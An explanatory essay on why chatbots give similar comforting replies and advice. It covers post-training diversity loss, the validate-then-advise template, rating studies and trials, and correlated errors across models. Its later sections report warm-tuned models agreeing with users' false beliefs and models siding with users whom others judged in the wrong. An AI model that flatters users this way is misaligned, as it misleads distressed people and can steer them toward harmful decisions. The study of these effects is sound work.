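Some of the variety that training removes comes from bad answers. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much variety was lost because wrong answers disappeared and how much because correct answers became more alike. Greater similarity among correct answers accounted for 83% of the loss on a test of following instructions precisely, 57 to 64% in mathematics, and less than 10% on one of the programming tests. A base model's replies to a bereaved person would include irrelevant and cruel ones, and losing those is good. But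 comforting replies can't be checked against a correct answer, so people would have to judge how much of the loss is an improvement.

#### How far the result carries over

The Olmo result may not hold for other models. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that variety in Tulu 3, another open model, fell from 22.5% to 5.3% between the base model and the end of preference tuning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference tuning destroyed it. The stage responsible probably differs from one model to another, depending on what each stage starts with and which examples it uses.

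Further evidence comes from Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked models to pick among options with stated probabilities and measured the share of probability that ended up in the wrong place. In OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the average error rose at every stage:

- 0.24 in the base model
- 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning
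- 0.41 after preference tuning
- 0.44 after reinforcement learning

The developer of one version of Mistral 7B describes only supervised fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning from human feedback, and that version also did worse than its base model (0.45 against 0.20). Extra training in itself doesn't seem to be the cause, because a Qwen model trained on trillions more words and word fragments of ordinary text and code was no worse than its base model, while the version trained to follow instructions was far worse.

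In one test, Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o 200 times to choose among three options with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the same numbers as in the worked example. It chose the first option 98% of the time. The power formula would need a power of nearly 8 to match that. Yet GPT-4o could describe the requested probabilities accurately when asked to do so in one reply, so the tuned model still has the information about the alternatives, but its choices rarely reflect it. Choosing a labelled option is very different from comforting someone, though, and a chatbot may behave differently when nobody has asked it to be random.

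Reinforcement learning alone seems to reduce variety much less. Versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning or penalty for moving away from the starting model, kept 93% of their variety on average. The feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues describe was evidently slow under those conditions. These versions were much less accurate, and their rewards came mostly from mathematics, programming and following instructions, so a reward for comforting people might have reduced their variety more.

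### Where the comforting style could come from

The mathematics explains how one kind of reply can crowd out others, but not why replies that restate and validate are the ones that prevail. None of the 15 Olmo tasks involved emotional support. The closest may be the questions about contested values, on which the Think line lost 78% of its variety. The evidence for where the comforting style comes from is therefore indirect, and several explanations are plausible.

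Counselling is an obvious source of the template. Counselling courses commonly teach students to reflect a client's feelings back before suggesting anything, and self-help books and advice columns have spread the habit. In the template study, the hired writers with training in psychology or a related field used the template's opening five times as often as Redditors did. Developers also deliberately add counselling conventions. OpenAI had clinicians write ideal replies to mental-health messages, and a model that learns from such replies will learn their form as well as their good judgment. Counselling's influence would explain the opening, which is the strictest part of the template.

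Written rules of behaviour may also make replies more alike. When Anthropic improved Claude's advice about relationships, a separate copy of Claude graded the replies against the company's principles. Human judges disagree about what is comforting, which limits how far one reply's average reward can exceed another's. A single grader with one set of principles may score the same kind of reply clearly higher nearly every time, which increases the difference in reward and concentrates the model's replies more heavily on that kind.

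Rules could also explain why models almost never tell personal stories. Such stories are common on Reddit, and base models learn from a lot of forum text. If preference tuning only exaggerated what was common, some models might tell stories constantly. Part of the reason they don't may be that every story is worded differently, as in the earlier calculation. But a rule requiring honesty is a simpler explanation, since a model would have to invent the story.

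Models probably suggest seeing a professional because of safety instructions. This sameness is intentional, and it can persist even when the wording varies widely. *Verbalized Sampling* reports a test with 353 harmful requests. Models refused 98.2% of the time when asked normally and 97.5% of the time when asked for several different answers at once. Their refusals to one request, about starting a forest fire, ranged from a flat "I can't" to a legal warning and an appeal to respect nature. A rule about crisis lines or therapists may similarly lead models to give the same advice in different words.

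Synthetic examples can carry all of these habits from one company to another. Such examples were already in use by 2023, when Robert Kirk and colleagues tested a model fine-tuned on examples from an OpenAI model. Olmo 3's training data included examples from models made by Alibaba and DeepSeek, and its Instruct line also used examples from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. If OpenAI's judges favored one style of sympathy, Olmo could have acquired it without its developers consulting those judges. Borrowed examples would also help explain why models from competing companies comfort people so similarly.

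Researchers have traced one stock pattern in language models' fiction to training data. Models write oddly often about a man called Elias and a lighthouse. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe work by Hamilton and Mimno, who found 3,053 such stories in the post-training data of one open model. Researchers could search for patterns in comforting replies the same way, since Olmo's training data is public. If thousands of its example replies restate the problem, validate the person's feelings and then give advice, supervised fine-tuning would be enough to explain why Olmo follows that template.

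Judges may also like the template itself. In the template study, ordinary readers rated the models' replies nearly half a point higher for empathy than the hired writers' replies. If the judges in preference tuning feel the same way, they don't consider the replies in the worked example equally good, and $r_{\text{true}}$ favours the template even without typicality bias. The exponential could easily amplify such an advantage until nearly all the model's replies follow the template.

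Trends in post-training may also explain the finding that GPT-5.1 and two Claude models validate more and advise less than GPT-4o did. Human writing about grief can't have changed that much in two years, so changes in the examples, rules or judges used in training are a more likely cause, although nobody outside the companies can say which.

### A test on messages of distress

The most useful comparison would be to give the same messages to a base model and to every later training stage of that model, and Olmo 3 is well suited to this. Researchers could take the 1,000 Reddit posts from the template study, collect perhaps 50 replies to each post at every stage, and label the tactics in each reply. Human reviewers would first need to remove irrelevant and abusive replies, so that the loss of bad replies doesn't count as homogenization.

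The base model writes differently if the prompt looks like a forum thread than if it looks like a conversation with an assistant, so the prompt can distort a comparison with the post-trained model. Jang and colleagues avoided this by holding the prompt fixed and adding the changes from post-training to the base model a quarter at a time. The errors grew as they added more of the changes, so the cause had to be in the model itself. The same procedure could show whether the template appears gradually or all at once.

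The typicality bias explanation can be tested by comparing the odds of different replies before and after preference tuning. If tuning only raises the old probabilities to a power, the logarithm of the odds between any two replies of equal quality should grow by the same factor. In the worked example, the log-odds of sympathy against a question triple from 0.51 to 1.53, and those of sympathy against practical help triple from 0.92 to 2.75. The factors would match less closely for broad kinds of reply, which combine many wordings. But if validation were rare before preference tuning and dominant afterwards, typicality bias could not be the main explanation.

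Finding the training stage at which the template appears would narrow the choice further. A sharp rise in its use during supervised fine-tuning would suggest that the example replies are responsible, while a rise during preference tuning would suggest the judges or the rules they follow. To establish the cause, researchers would have to train the same base model three times: once with the usual data, once without the synthetic replies to people in distress, and once without the safety examples. If the template still appeared after each omission, the most likely remaining sources would be the judges' preferences and the text used in the model's initial training.

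## Why do people like the template, and does it help them?

The judges who help train chatbots may favour the template, and other readers seem to like it too. When people compare a model's comforting reply with a person's, they usually rate the model's higher. But most of these readers were not in trouble themselves, and they scored one reply at a time. Trials that followed people for weeks had much less favourable results.

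### Ratings of single replies

*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews the psychological experiments. According to Gueorguieva and colleagues, all 19 effects in the review favour text written by AI, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. If ratings of AI and human replies follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen AI reply would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time.

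In health care the gap looks wider. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) found higher empathy ratings for AI in 13 of 15 studies, with both exceptions in dermatology. The pooled effect was 0.87, which would mean that AI is rated more empathic in about 73% of pairings. But 97% of the variation between the studies reflects real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular setting.

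A typical study in the review took a patient's written question, collected one answer from a health professional and one from ChatGPT, hid the sources, and asked someone to score each answer for empathy from 1 to 5. The scorers were doctors, students, members of the public, or patients standing in for other patients, and none of them had asked the question. Only one study used a validated empathy scale, although *AI is beating doctors at empathy* (Howick, 2025), a popular article by one of the reviewers, describes the tools as validated. Howcroft and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be moderate in nine studies and serious in six. Only one of the 15 studies was about requests for mental-health support.

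The human replies may also have been easy to beat. Howick argues that health care has turned doctors into robots. If so, part of the gap reflects poor working conditions. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) provides a rough check. Participants imagined painful situations, such as arriving to find that their father had died in his sleep, and then read a reply. They rated GPT-4o's replies 0.83 points higher for empathy, on a seven-point scale, than replies by undergraduate research assistants. The AI's lead was only 0.18 in another experiment, where the human replies came from crisis responders or from online writers whose work others had already rated as highly empathetic. That experiment also used different situations, half of them happy, but the comparison suggests that the AI has a much smaller advantage over people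 who are good at comforting others than over average people.

People who rate a single reply can't notice homogenization. The participants who read the research assistants' replies are a partial exception, since each read about eight AI replies on average and still preferred them overall. But reading eight replies to eight different imagined troubles in one sitting is a mild test, and an average can't show whether participants liked the replies less by the eighth.

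### Knowing that a machine wrote it

Telling people that a reply came from AI tends to lower its rating. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people described their own emotional situations. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. These participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Among them, those who suspected without prompting that AI had helped the writer gave lower ratings.

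The effect came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. This makes sense, because "I'm so sorry" means little if nobody is sorry, while an accurate summary of the problem or a sensible suggestion is just as useful from a machine. The label should therefore weaken the template's opening expression of feeling more than its paraphrasing or advice, though nobody seems to have tested the tactics separately.

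*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments that found a much smaller penalty for AI labels. Participants rated advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. In the first experiment, the AI's advice averaged 4.13 out of 5 for quality with a human label and 3.91 with an AI label, but the overall effect of labels did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance. These participants were judging advice meant for someone else, whereas Rubin and colleagues' participants had told their own stories, and it probably matters more to people whether anyone cares when the trouble is their own.

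Festor and colleagues' texts were also unusual. GPT-4 had been told to sound human, and the study used only the 50 pieces of its advice that earlier readers had found most human. Even so, the AI did not lead on one of the four ratings, which was whether the author seemed to have had similar feelings or experiences. Self-disclosure is also the human tactic that models most noticeably lack.

In real life people usually know whether they are talking to a chatbot, so the advantage of AI-written text and the penalty for the AI label apply together and may roughly cancel out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier experiment in which people felt equally heard by AI and by humans when the labels were accurate. Wenger and colleagues also used accurate labels and still found higher ratings for AI, but their participants rated AI replies only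 when they had chosen AI, and they chose a human 57 to 62% of the time.

How people rate AI support depends heavily on whether they chose it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) had people choose between a human stranger and an AI, then randomly assigned them one or the other for a five-minute chat about a recent emotional experience. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Participants who chose AI and got it rated the conversation well above those who talked to a stranger. Participants who wanted a person but got AI were somewhat more satisfied than those who talked to a stranger, but did not rate the conversation as more empathic or enjoyable. When a language model scored the AI's messages for empathy, the scores did not differ by whether participants had chosen AI, so the difference in ratings seems to lie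 in how people received the messages.

Most participants in these experiments (63 to 70%) chose AI, perhaps because the alternative was a stranger who might judge them. The standard finding that people prefer AI comfort may therefore describe the majority who are open to it and obscure a minority whom the same words help less. *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* quotes users who were similarly divided. One called the chatbot's mimicked empathy "annoying", while another found a message "kind" despite knowing it was automated.

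### Why acknowledging feelings first tends to work

Research on how people support each other helps explain the template's appeal. Distressed people often resist advice from someone who hasn't shown any understanding of the problem, since it can sound like criticism or a way of ending the conversation. Communication researchers have therefore recommended offering emotional support first, then exploring the problem together, and then giving advice. The template starts with emotional support and ends with advice, but it mostly leaves out the exploration, which would require asking questions.

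*Empathy on Demand*, the study of support after verbal harassment, presents a similar theory based on what the distressed person needs. Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand propose that people feel heard when a supporter shows understanding of their situation, validates their emotions and helps them to act. Paraphrasing, validation and advice each roughly match one of these needs.

However, the ratings can't show that readers like the order, because model replies also differ from human ones in polish, tone and much else. To isolate the effect of order, researchers would have to give distressed people the same sentences in different orders and ask which version they preferred.

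According to another line of research, support works best when it matches the need. In the theory of optimal matching, someone facing a problem they can change, such as a failed exam, benefits mainly from information and practical help, while someone facing a loss they can't change benefits mainly from emotional support. The template offers some of each, which is a way to hedge when the supporter doesn't know what the person needs.

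An invented example shows why hedging between sympathy and advice earns good ratings. Suppose 60% of people mainly want sympathy and 40% mainly want advice. They rate a reply 5 out of 5 if it is the kind they want, 2 if it is the other kind, and 4 if it mixes both. Sympathy alone averages $0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 2 = 3.8$, advice alone averages 3.2, and the mixture averages 4. Training that rewards the highest average would favour the mixture, even though it is nobody's favourite. A supporter who asked each person what they wanted and replied accordingly could average 5.

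### Where a fixed order fits badly

The template works worst for people whose needs are far from the average, such as those who want no advice at all. A man whose wife has just died may want to talk about how they met, and a suggestion that he join a bereavement group, however gently put, makes his grief sound like a problem to solve. Even the newer models in the template study gave advice in more than half of their replies. He could tell the chatbot not to give advice, but he would have to expect it and have the energy to say so.

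The template also reflects an assumption that comfort means talking about the trouble. Psychologists call this explicit support and contrast it with implicit support, such as sharing a meal with someone without mentioning what happened. A reply that begins by naming the person's problem and feelings can't offer this indirect kind of comfort. In cross-cultural research, people of East Asian background have on average been less inclined than European Americans to seek explicit support, often because they don't want to burden others or disturb a relationship. This average difference is a poor guide to any one person. People also don't need to worry about burdening a chatbot, which may partly explain why so many of the young South Korean job seekers in the recruitment service's poll turned to AI first.

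Compulsive reassurance-seeking is the most worrying case. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may keep asking whether they hit a cyclist on the drive home. Reassurance brings relief for a few minutes, but then the doubt returns and they ask again because asking stopped the fear last time. Therapists commonly advise relatives to acknowledge the fear without answering the question. The template's opening would suit this person well, but its next step is to offer information, such as that a driver would surely have noticed a collision, and this reassurance keeps the cycle going.

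A rater would probably find any one of those replies kind and accurate, because the harm comes from repetition. A chatbot can keep answering all night, after relatives would have tired and refused. These concerns are based on research and clinical experience with human support, and the rating studies did not test chatbots with people who have this problem.

### The case for a dependable reply

A friend who knows what to say is better than a template, but many people don't have a friend like that awake at 2 a.m. They may have a tired spouse, a relative who changes the subject, or strangers online. Shi and colleagues found that participants who had chosen a human and got one received less emotional support than they had expected. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared model-written advice with the top-voted advice on Reddit, which is a much stronger competitor than a random comment. They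 ranked the models' advice higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth.

The most detailed case for consistency comes from the study of verbal harassment. Its 3,652 replies were all about the same six abusive online comments, which ranged from mild insults to "You deserve to die". Members of the public wrote 604 of the replies, 216 mental-health professionals wrote 648, and four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and Pixtral) wrote the other 2,400. GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 7. Another 431 people then imagined receiving one of the comments and rated a selection of the replies. The only model replies in that selection were GPT-4o's. The table gives average scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

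| Quality and rater | Models | Professionals | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, rated by GPT-4o | 5.86 (0.38) | 2.64 (1.56) | 2.33 (1.42) |
| Understanding, rated by readers | 4.95 (1.25) | 4.23 (1.45) | 4.11 (1.45) |
| Validation, rated by GPT-4o | 5.92 (0.35) | 2.44 (1.47) | 2.60 (1.49) |
| Validation, rated by readers | 5.25 (1.27) | 4.07 (1.65) | 4.38 (1.65) |
| Feeling heard, rated by readers | 5.43 (1.28) | 4.15 (1.80) | 4.39 (1.81) |

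GPT-4o scored the models higher than people, and its scores for them were far more tightly clustered, but it probably exaggerated both differences. The scores were whole numbers, so an average of 5.86 and a standard deviation of 0.38 mean that nearly every model reply got a 5 or a 6, mostly a 6. The scale was too coarse to show much variety among them. GPT-4o may also give higher scores to writing like its own. The readers saw a gap in understanding between the models and people that was less than a quarter as large.

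The readers' scores still favour the model, especially at the low end. If the scores for feeling heard roughly follow bell curves, about 3% of scores for the model's replies would be below 3 out of 7, compared with 22 to 26% for people's replies. Some of this spread comes from differences between readers rather than between replies. Someone who has just received a death threat may reasonably care more about avoiding a reply that makes things worse than about the chance of getting an exceptionally good one. Readers preferred the model's reply 68% of the time overall and 81% of the time after the severe comments.

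The human writers were at a disadvantage. The professionals were answering a single hostile comment with no information about the person, unlike in their normal work. The members of the public were advising an imaginary friend, so they couldn't know whether the insult hit a sore point, as they would with a real friend.

Models can also be consistent in the kind of advice they favor. About three quarters of the strategies that the members of the public suggested were forms of avoidance, such as ignoring or blocking the harasser. Among the models' strategies, 65% were active, such as reporting or confronting the harasser or seeking support. A model that habitually favors action could repeatedly give the wrong advice in cases where confrontation is dangerous.

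### Being liked and being helped

The readers in the harassment study also scored the model's replies higher for helping them cope, though they had not used the replies to cope with anything. The questions were about whether the reply helped them break the problem into parts or make a plan. GPT-4o's replies would do well on these questions because models offered an average of 5.6 strategies per reply, compared with 1.3 for people. To find out whether comfort helps, researchers have to measure how people are doing some time later.

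The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial that separates the two questions. Researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a fellow student they didn't know, chat with an AI "friend" called Sam, or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. They had designed Sam to listen, validate feelings and check in, much as the template does. Sam expressed more empathy than the students' human partners, and students reported less negative mood after chatting with it than after journaling. But only those who texted another student became less lonely.

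Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that people also need to give support, which a chatbot gives them no chance to do. The students did reciprocate more often with a person than with Sam. This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it directly, and a new classmate has other advantages, such as the possibility of meeting in person. People with fewer opportunities to make friends might benefit more from a chatbot.

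Larger trials have also found little lasting benefit. In the four-week British trial, Kirk and colleagues compared their daily users with 1,506 people who had only one conversation that month, and found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. Participants found the warmer versions of the model more engaging than the colder ones, but rated them only 0.2 points more helpful on a 100-point scale, a difference that could easily be chance. They also rated emotional conversations 4.3 points less helpful than political ones. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people will like a warm style less in the long run than the short-term preferences developers use in training suggest.

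In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues describe a trial with 2,302 British participants. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. But the researchers found no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with casual conversation.

Both British samples were meant to represent the general population, most of whom are not in crisis. Someone who is doing fine has little room to improve, so these trials can't rule out a benefit for a person in the first month of grief. They do show that high ratings are not enough to establish such a benefit.

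Programmes designed for a particular purpose have done better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports on a randomised trial of Flourish, an app that uses generative AI to give support based on psychological research. Its users had more positive feelings and less loneliness, and their sense of flourishing declined less over the semester. Gueorguieva and colleagues also cite a clinical trial in which a therapy chatbot seemed to reduce symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. These results suggest that a chatbot can help when its conversations follow a method. There is much weaker evidence that the comforting template helps on its own, though the trials differ too much in their users and comparison groups to be sure.

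The evidence on sustained companionship is less encouraging. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) finds that it predicts less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. This doesn't prove causation, since people who are withdrawing from others for some other reason may turn to AI. Still, liking the AI may well be enough to keep people coming back. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, 70% of those who had talked to the AI for five minutes wanted to talk to AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person.

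### When validation becomes agreement

A chatbot might tell the woman whose sister left her off the wedding list that anyone would be hurt by that, which validates her feeling. If she adds that her sister did it out of spite, and the chatbot says that this does sound spiteful, it has endorsed a belief it can't check, because it has heard only one side. The two replies could be almost equally warm. In the Association for Psychological Science article, the psychologist Desmond Ong warns that validating language could be very harmful in the wrong context. The article's example is someone considering suicide.

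Training a model to sound warmer seems to make it more likely to go from validating people's feelings to validating their beliefs. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had chatbot replies from real conversations rewritten to be warmer, with more empathy, validation and informal language but the same content. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, on the rewritten replies, then tested the models on medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

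The table shows how many more wrong answers the warm models gave than the originals, in percentage points.

| Message to the model | Extra errors |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a mistaken belief.

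Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Most of the warm models did as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not become less capable overall. Shorter replies explained little of the difference. Three models fine-tuned on colder versions of the same conversations made about as many errors as the original models, or fewer, which suggests that warmth, not fine-tuning in general, caused the extra errors. The warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways, though, and the experiment doesn't show whether validation, informality or something else caused them.

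A likely cause is that people often soften the truth to be kind, so warmth and white lies go together in the text that models learn from. If so, training a model to comfort people may also train it to agree with them, unless the examples show comfort without agreement. Readers may not object, since GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy in *When AI Gives Advice*. *Tailored to you* (2026) notes that sycophantic advice can change how people feel about their relationships.

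Ibrahim and colleagues could count errors easily because their questions had known answers, which messages of distress seldom have. If the grieving writer decides that the brother's silence proves he never cared, raters have no known answer to check the chatbot's reply against and could easily mistake agreement for empathy.

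## What follows when many people get the same advice?

People who tell a chatbot about a quarrel or a loss often want to know what to do. If a few models advise millions of people, the same bad recommendation can reach many of them, and asking a second chatbot may not expose it. Models share a cautious, reassuring approach to personal problems, but it is much less certain that they lead many people to the same decisions.

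### Talk it over or leave?

In the largest comparison, *Recognition Without Authorization*, Van Nuenen (2026) collected 11,565 posts from Reddit's relationship advice forum, had four inexpensive models reply to each, and compared their replies with the top-voted comments. The "leave ratio" in the table measures the balance between language about leaving a partner and language about staying.

| | Reddit | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | DeepSeek v3.2 | Ministral 8B | GPT-4.1-nano |
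|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave ratio, all posts | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Leave ratio, 153 posts where most commenters favoured leaving | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Therapeutic terms per 1,000 words or fragments | 2.4 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 9.5 | 11.0 |

All four models were less likely than the commenters to favour leaving. They used two to five times as much therapeutic language and spread it more evenly across topics. When someone asked about splitting the rent with a partner who earned more, a commenter suggested 60/40, while a model wrote about honouring one's boundaries around financial security.

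But the models also differed from each other, so the advice a person got could depend on which one they asked. One woman's boyfriend expected her to cook, clean and travel 70 miles to his apartment. DeepSeek told her to leave him, while GPT-4.1-nano analysed the relationship under seven headings and ended by inviting her to reconsider it.

Van Nuenen argues that the models are cautious however clear the case is, because the gap between their leave ratios and the commenters' widens on posts where commenters agree. But the ratios rise by about the same proportion on those posts, by half for the commenters and by 40 to 70% for the models, so the models do respond to clearer cases, from a lower starting point. Better evidence for van Nuenen's view comes from 891 posts that all four models classed as involving harm. The models' leave ratio on those posts was only 0.39, against 0.64 for the commenters,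 so a failure to notice the harm can't explain their caution.

The commenters aren't a standard of good advice. They hear one side, and voters on the forum reward certainty, so van Nuenen treats them as an extreme case. The models' caution is probably right sometimes, but it looks much worse in the case of a woman whose husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment told her to start making an exit plan. GPT-4.1-nano suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling, which could be dangerous if he is violent.

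Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a similar leaning in *Social Sycophancy*, where they put 3,027 personal questions to eight models. In 53% of the models' replies, but only 17% of people's, the advice was limited to ways of coping or thinking that would not change the situation. This seems to contradict the study of verbal harassment, in which most of the models' suggestions were active. The results differ partly because the harassment study counted seeking support as active, while Cheng and colleagues counted talking to someone as indirect.

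For newer models, the evidence is about how they approach a reply, not what they recommend. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro 1,280 situations from Reddit. A smaller model sorted the replies into five approaches: comfort that respects the person's own judgement, comfort that bypasses it, constructive challenge, neutral practical help, and criticism that offers no way forward. The first approach accounted for 91 to 99.8% of the models' replies and 46% of those written by people. The effective number of approaches was 3.87 for people and at most 1.45 for the models. Other judges found gaps of different sizes, but always in the same direction.

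Kumar, Vold and colleagues also traced this approach through the training of a small Olmo 3 model, using a larger set of situations. It made up 27% of the base model's replies, 70% after supervised fine-tuning, 78% after preference tuning and 74% at the end. In this model, most of the reassuring style appeared during supervised fine-tuning on example answers, before preference tuning. Asking the finished model again doesn't help much. At least one of six replies offered a constructive challenge in only 8% of the situations that called for one, compared with 97% for support in situations that called for it.

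Models share another habit when the facts are unclear. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) tested three models on ambiguous social situations, such as a friend's odd remark. The models differed in style, but they usually settled on an interpretation, whether or not the evidence justified one. Only 9 of their 72 replies left the ambiguity open.

### A thousand advisers or one

When people share an adviser, the number who get bad advice is harder to predict. Imagine 1,000 people who face the same choice, and advisers who each get it wrong 10% of the time. If everyone has a separate, independent adviser, about 100 people get bad advice, and the number nearly always falls between 80 and 120. If all 1,000 rely on one adviser who makes a single judgement, there is a 90% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 10% chance that everybody does. The average is 100 in both cases, but the standard deviation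 is 9.5 with separate advisers and 300 with a shared one.

A second opinion also loses its value. If two advisers are each wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong 1% of the time when their errors are independent ($0.1 \times 0.1$), but 10% of the time when the advisers are identical.

Real models fall somewhere in between. Let $p$ be the error rate, $n$ the number of people, and $\rho$ the correlation between any two advisers' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. Then

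$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

and the standard deviation of the number of people with bad advice is

$$\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]}$$

With a correlation of only 0.1, two advisers are both wrong 1.9% of the time, so a second opinion is still well worth having. But the standard deviation of the total number of bad outcomes is 95, ten times what it would be with independent advisers, which makes the total much harder to predict.

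The example is too simple, because people don't all face the same choice, and a model that errs on 10% of problems won't usually be wrong for everybody at once. Suppose instead that the 1,000 people have ten kinds of trouble, with 100 people in each group, and that the shared model reliably mishandles one kind. Exactly 100 people get bad advice, so the total is no more variable than with independent advisers. But all 100 have the same kind of trouble, and asking the model again won't help any of them. With independent advisers, about ten people in each group would get bad advice, and most of them could correct it by asking someone else. This version is probably more accurate for people with unusual needs, such as compulsive reassurance-seekers.

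Models also adapt to what people tell them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people discussed a donation decision with a model or another person. The model accommodated the view of each person it advised, and so came to resemble them. Participants found it more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but their final donations didn't differ from those of people who had received no advice.

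*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports some evidence against convergence. In its experiment, people discussed dilemmas with a chatbot and then wrote their own advice. Each person's advice resembled what their own chatbot had written more than what the same model had written to someone else about the same dilemma. But people who used the same provider's model did not write more similar advice.

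How similar people's choices become may depend on how much they leave to the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) reports that in programming contests, the choices people kept for themselves stayed varied, while the choices they delegated converged on common defaults. By analogy, a woman who asks what to do about her sister is more likely to get the default answer than one who has already decided to write to her sister and asks only for help with the letter.

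Finally, people can ignore advice. Most participants in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues reported following GPT-4o's advice, but *Tailored to you* cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons.

### Monoculture and shared mistakes

Economists and computer scientists have studied reliance on shared advisers under the name algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with fields of a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled this mathematically in 2021. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), they showed that welfare can fall when many decision makers adopt the same algorithm, even if it is better than any alternative available to each of them, because they then make the same errors. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) studied what they call outcome homogenization, in which the same individuals get the same decision from systems run by different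 organisations. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes their explanation, the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that systems built on the same foundation model or training data will tend to exclude the same people.

Both theories are mainly about decisions such as hiring, and they only partly apply to comforting people. Employers choose from the same pool of applicants, so one firm's mistake changes which applicants are left for the next. Two grieving strangers who ask a chatbot what to do aren't competing for anything. The worry about exclusion applies better, since a person whose trouble every model mishandles could try them all and never get suitable advice.

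Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated how often applicants are rejected by every employer in a job market. Each of 20 employers interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the rankings were random and independent, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews ($0.75^{20}$). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of that 20% may have been unsuited to the job and would have been rejected by 20 human recruiters too, so the comparison may overstate the harm.

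Philosophers are divided too. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion, and they think that people's agency counts partly for monoculture and partly against it. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 theory.

The correlation between models' errors is well established for factual questions. Kim and colleagues used two large sets of multiple-choice results to study questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Across 71 models in one set, a pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Across 349 models in the other, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer errors but have a larger share of them in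 common.

A newer test on legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found that failing models picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model (90.5%). On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so when the best model was wrong, some other model was right at least 83% of the time. Someone who asked all 15 would usually get the right answer but have no reliable way to identify it.

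Neither study included people, who also choose wrong answers that seem right. Personal advice can seldom be marked right or wrong, so we can only infer from these tests that the models' errors are correlated in advice about grief or marriage. That inference is reasonable because the models' approaches are so similar, but nobody knows how strong the correlation is.

### What agreement does to a quarrel

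The best-documented error that models share in personal advice is a tendency to take the user's side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When given 2,000 posts whose writers Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the models affirmed the writers' actions 51% of the time.

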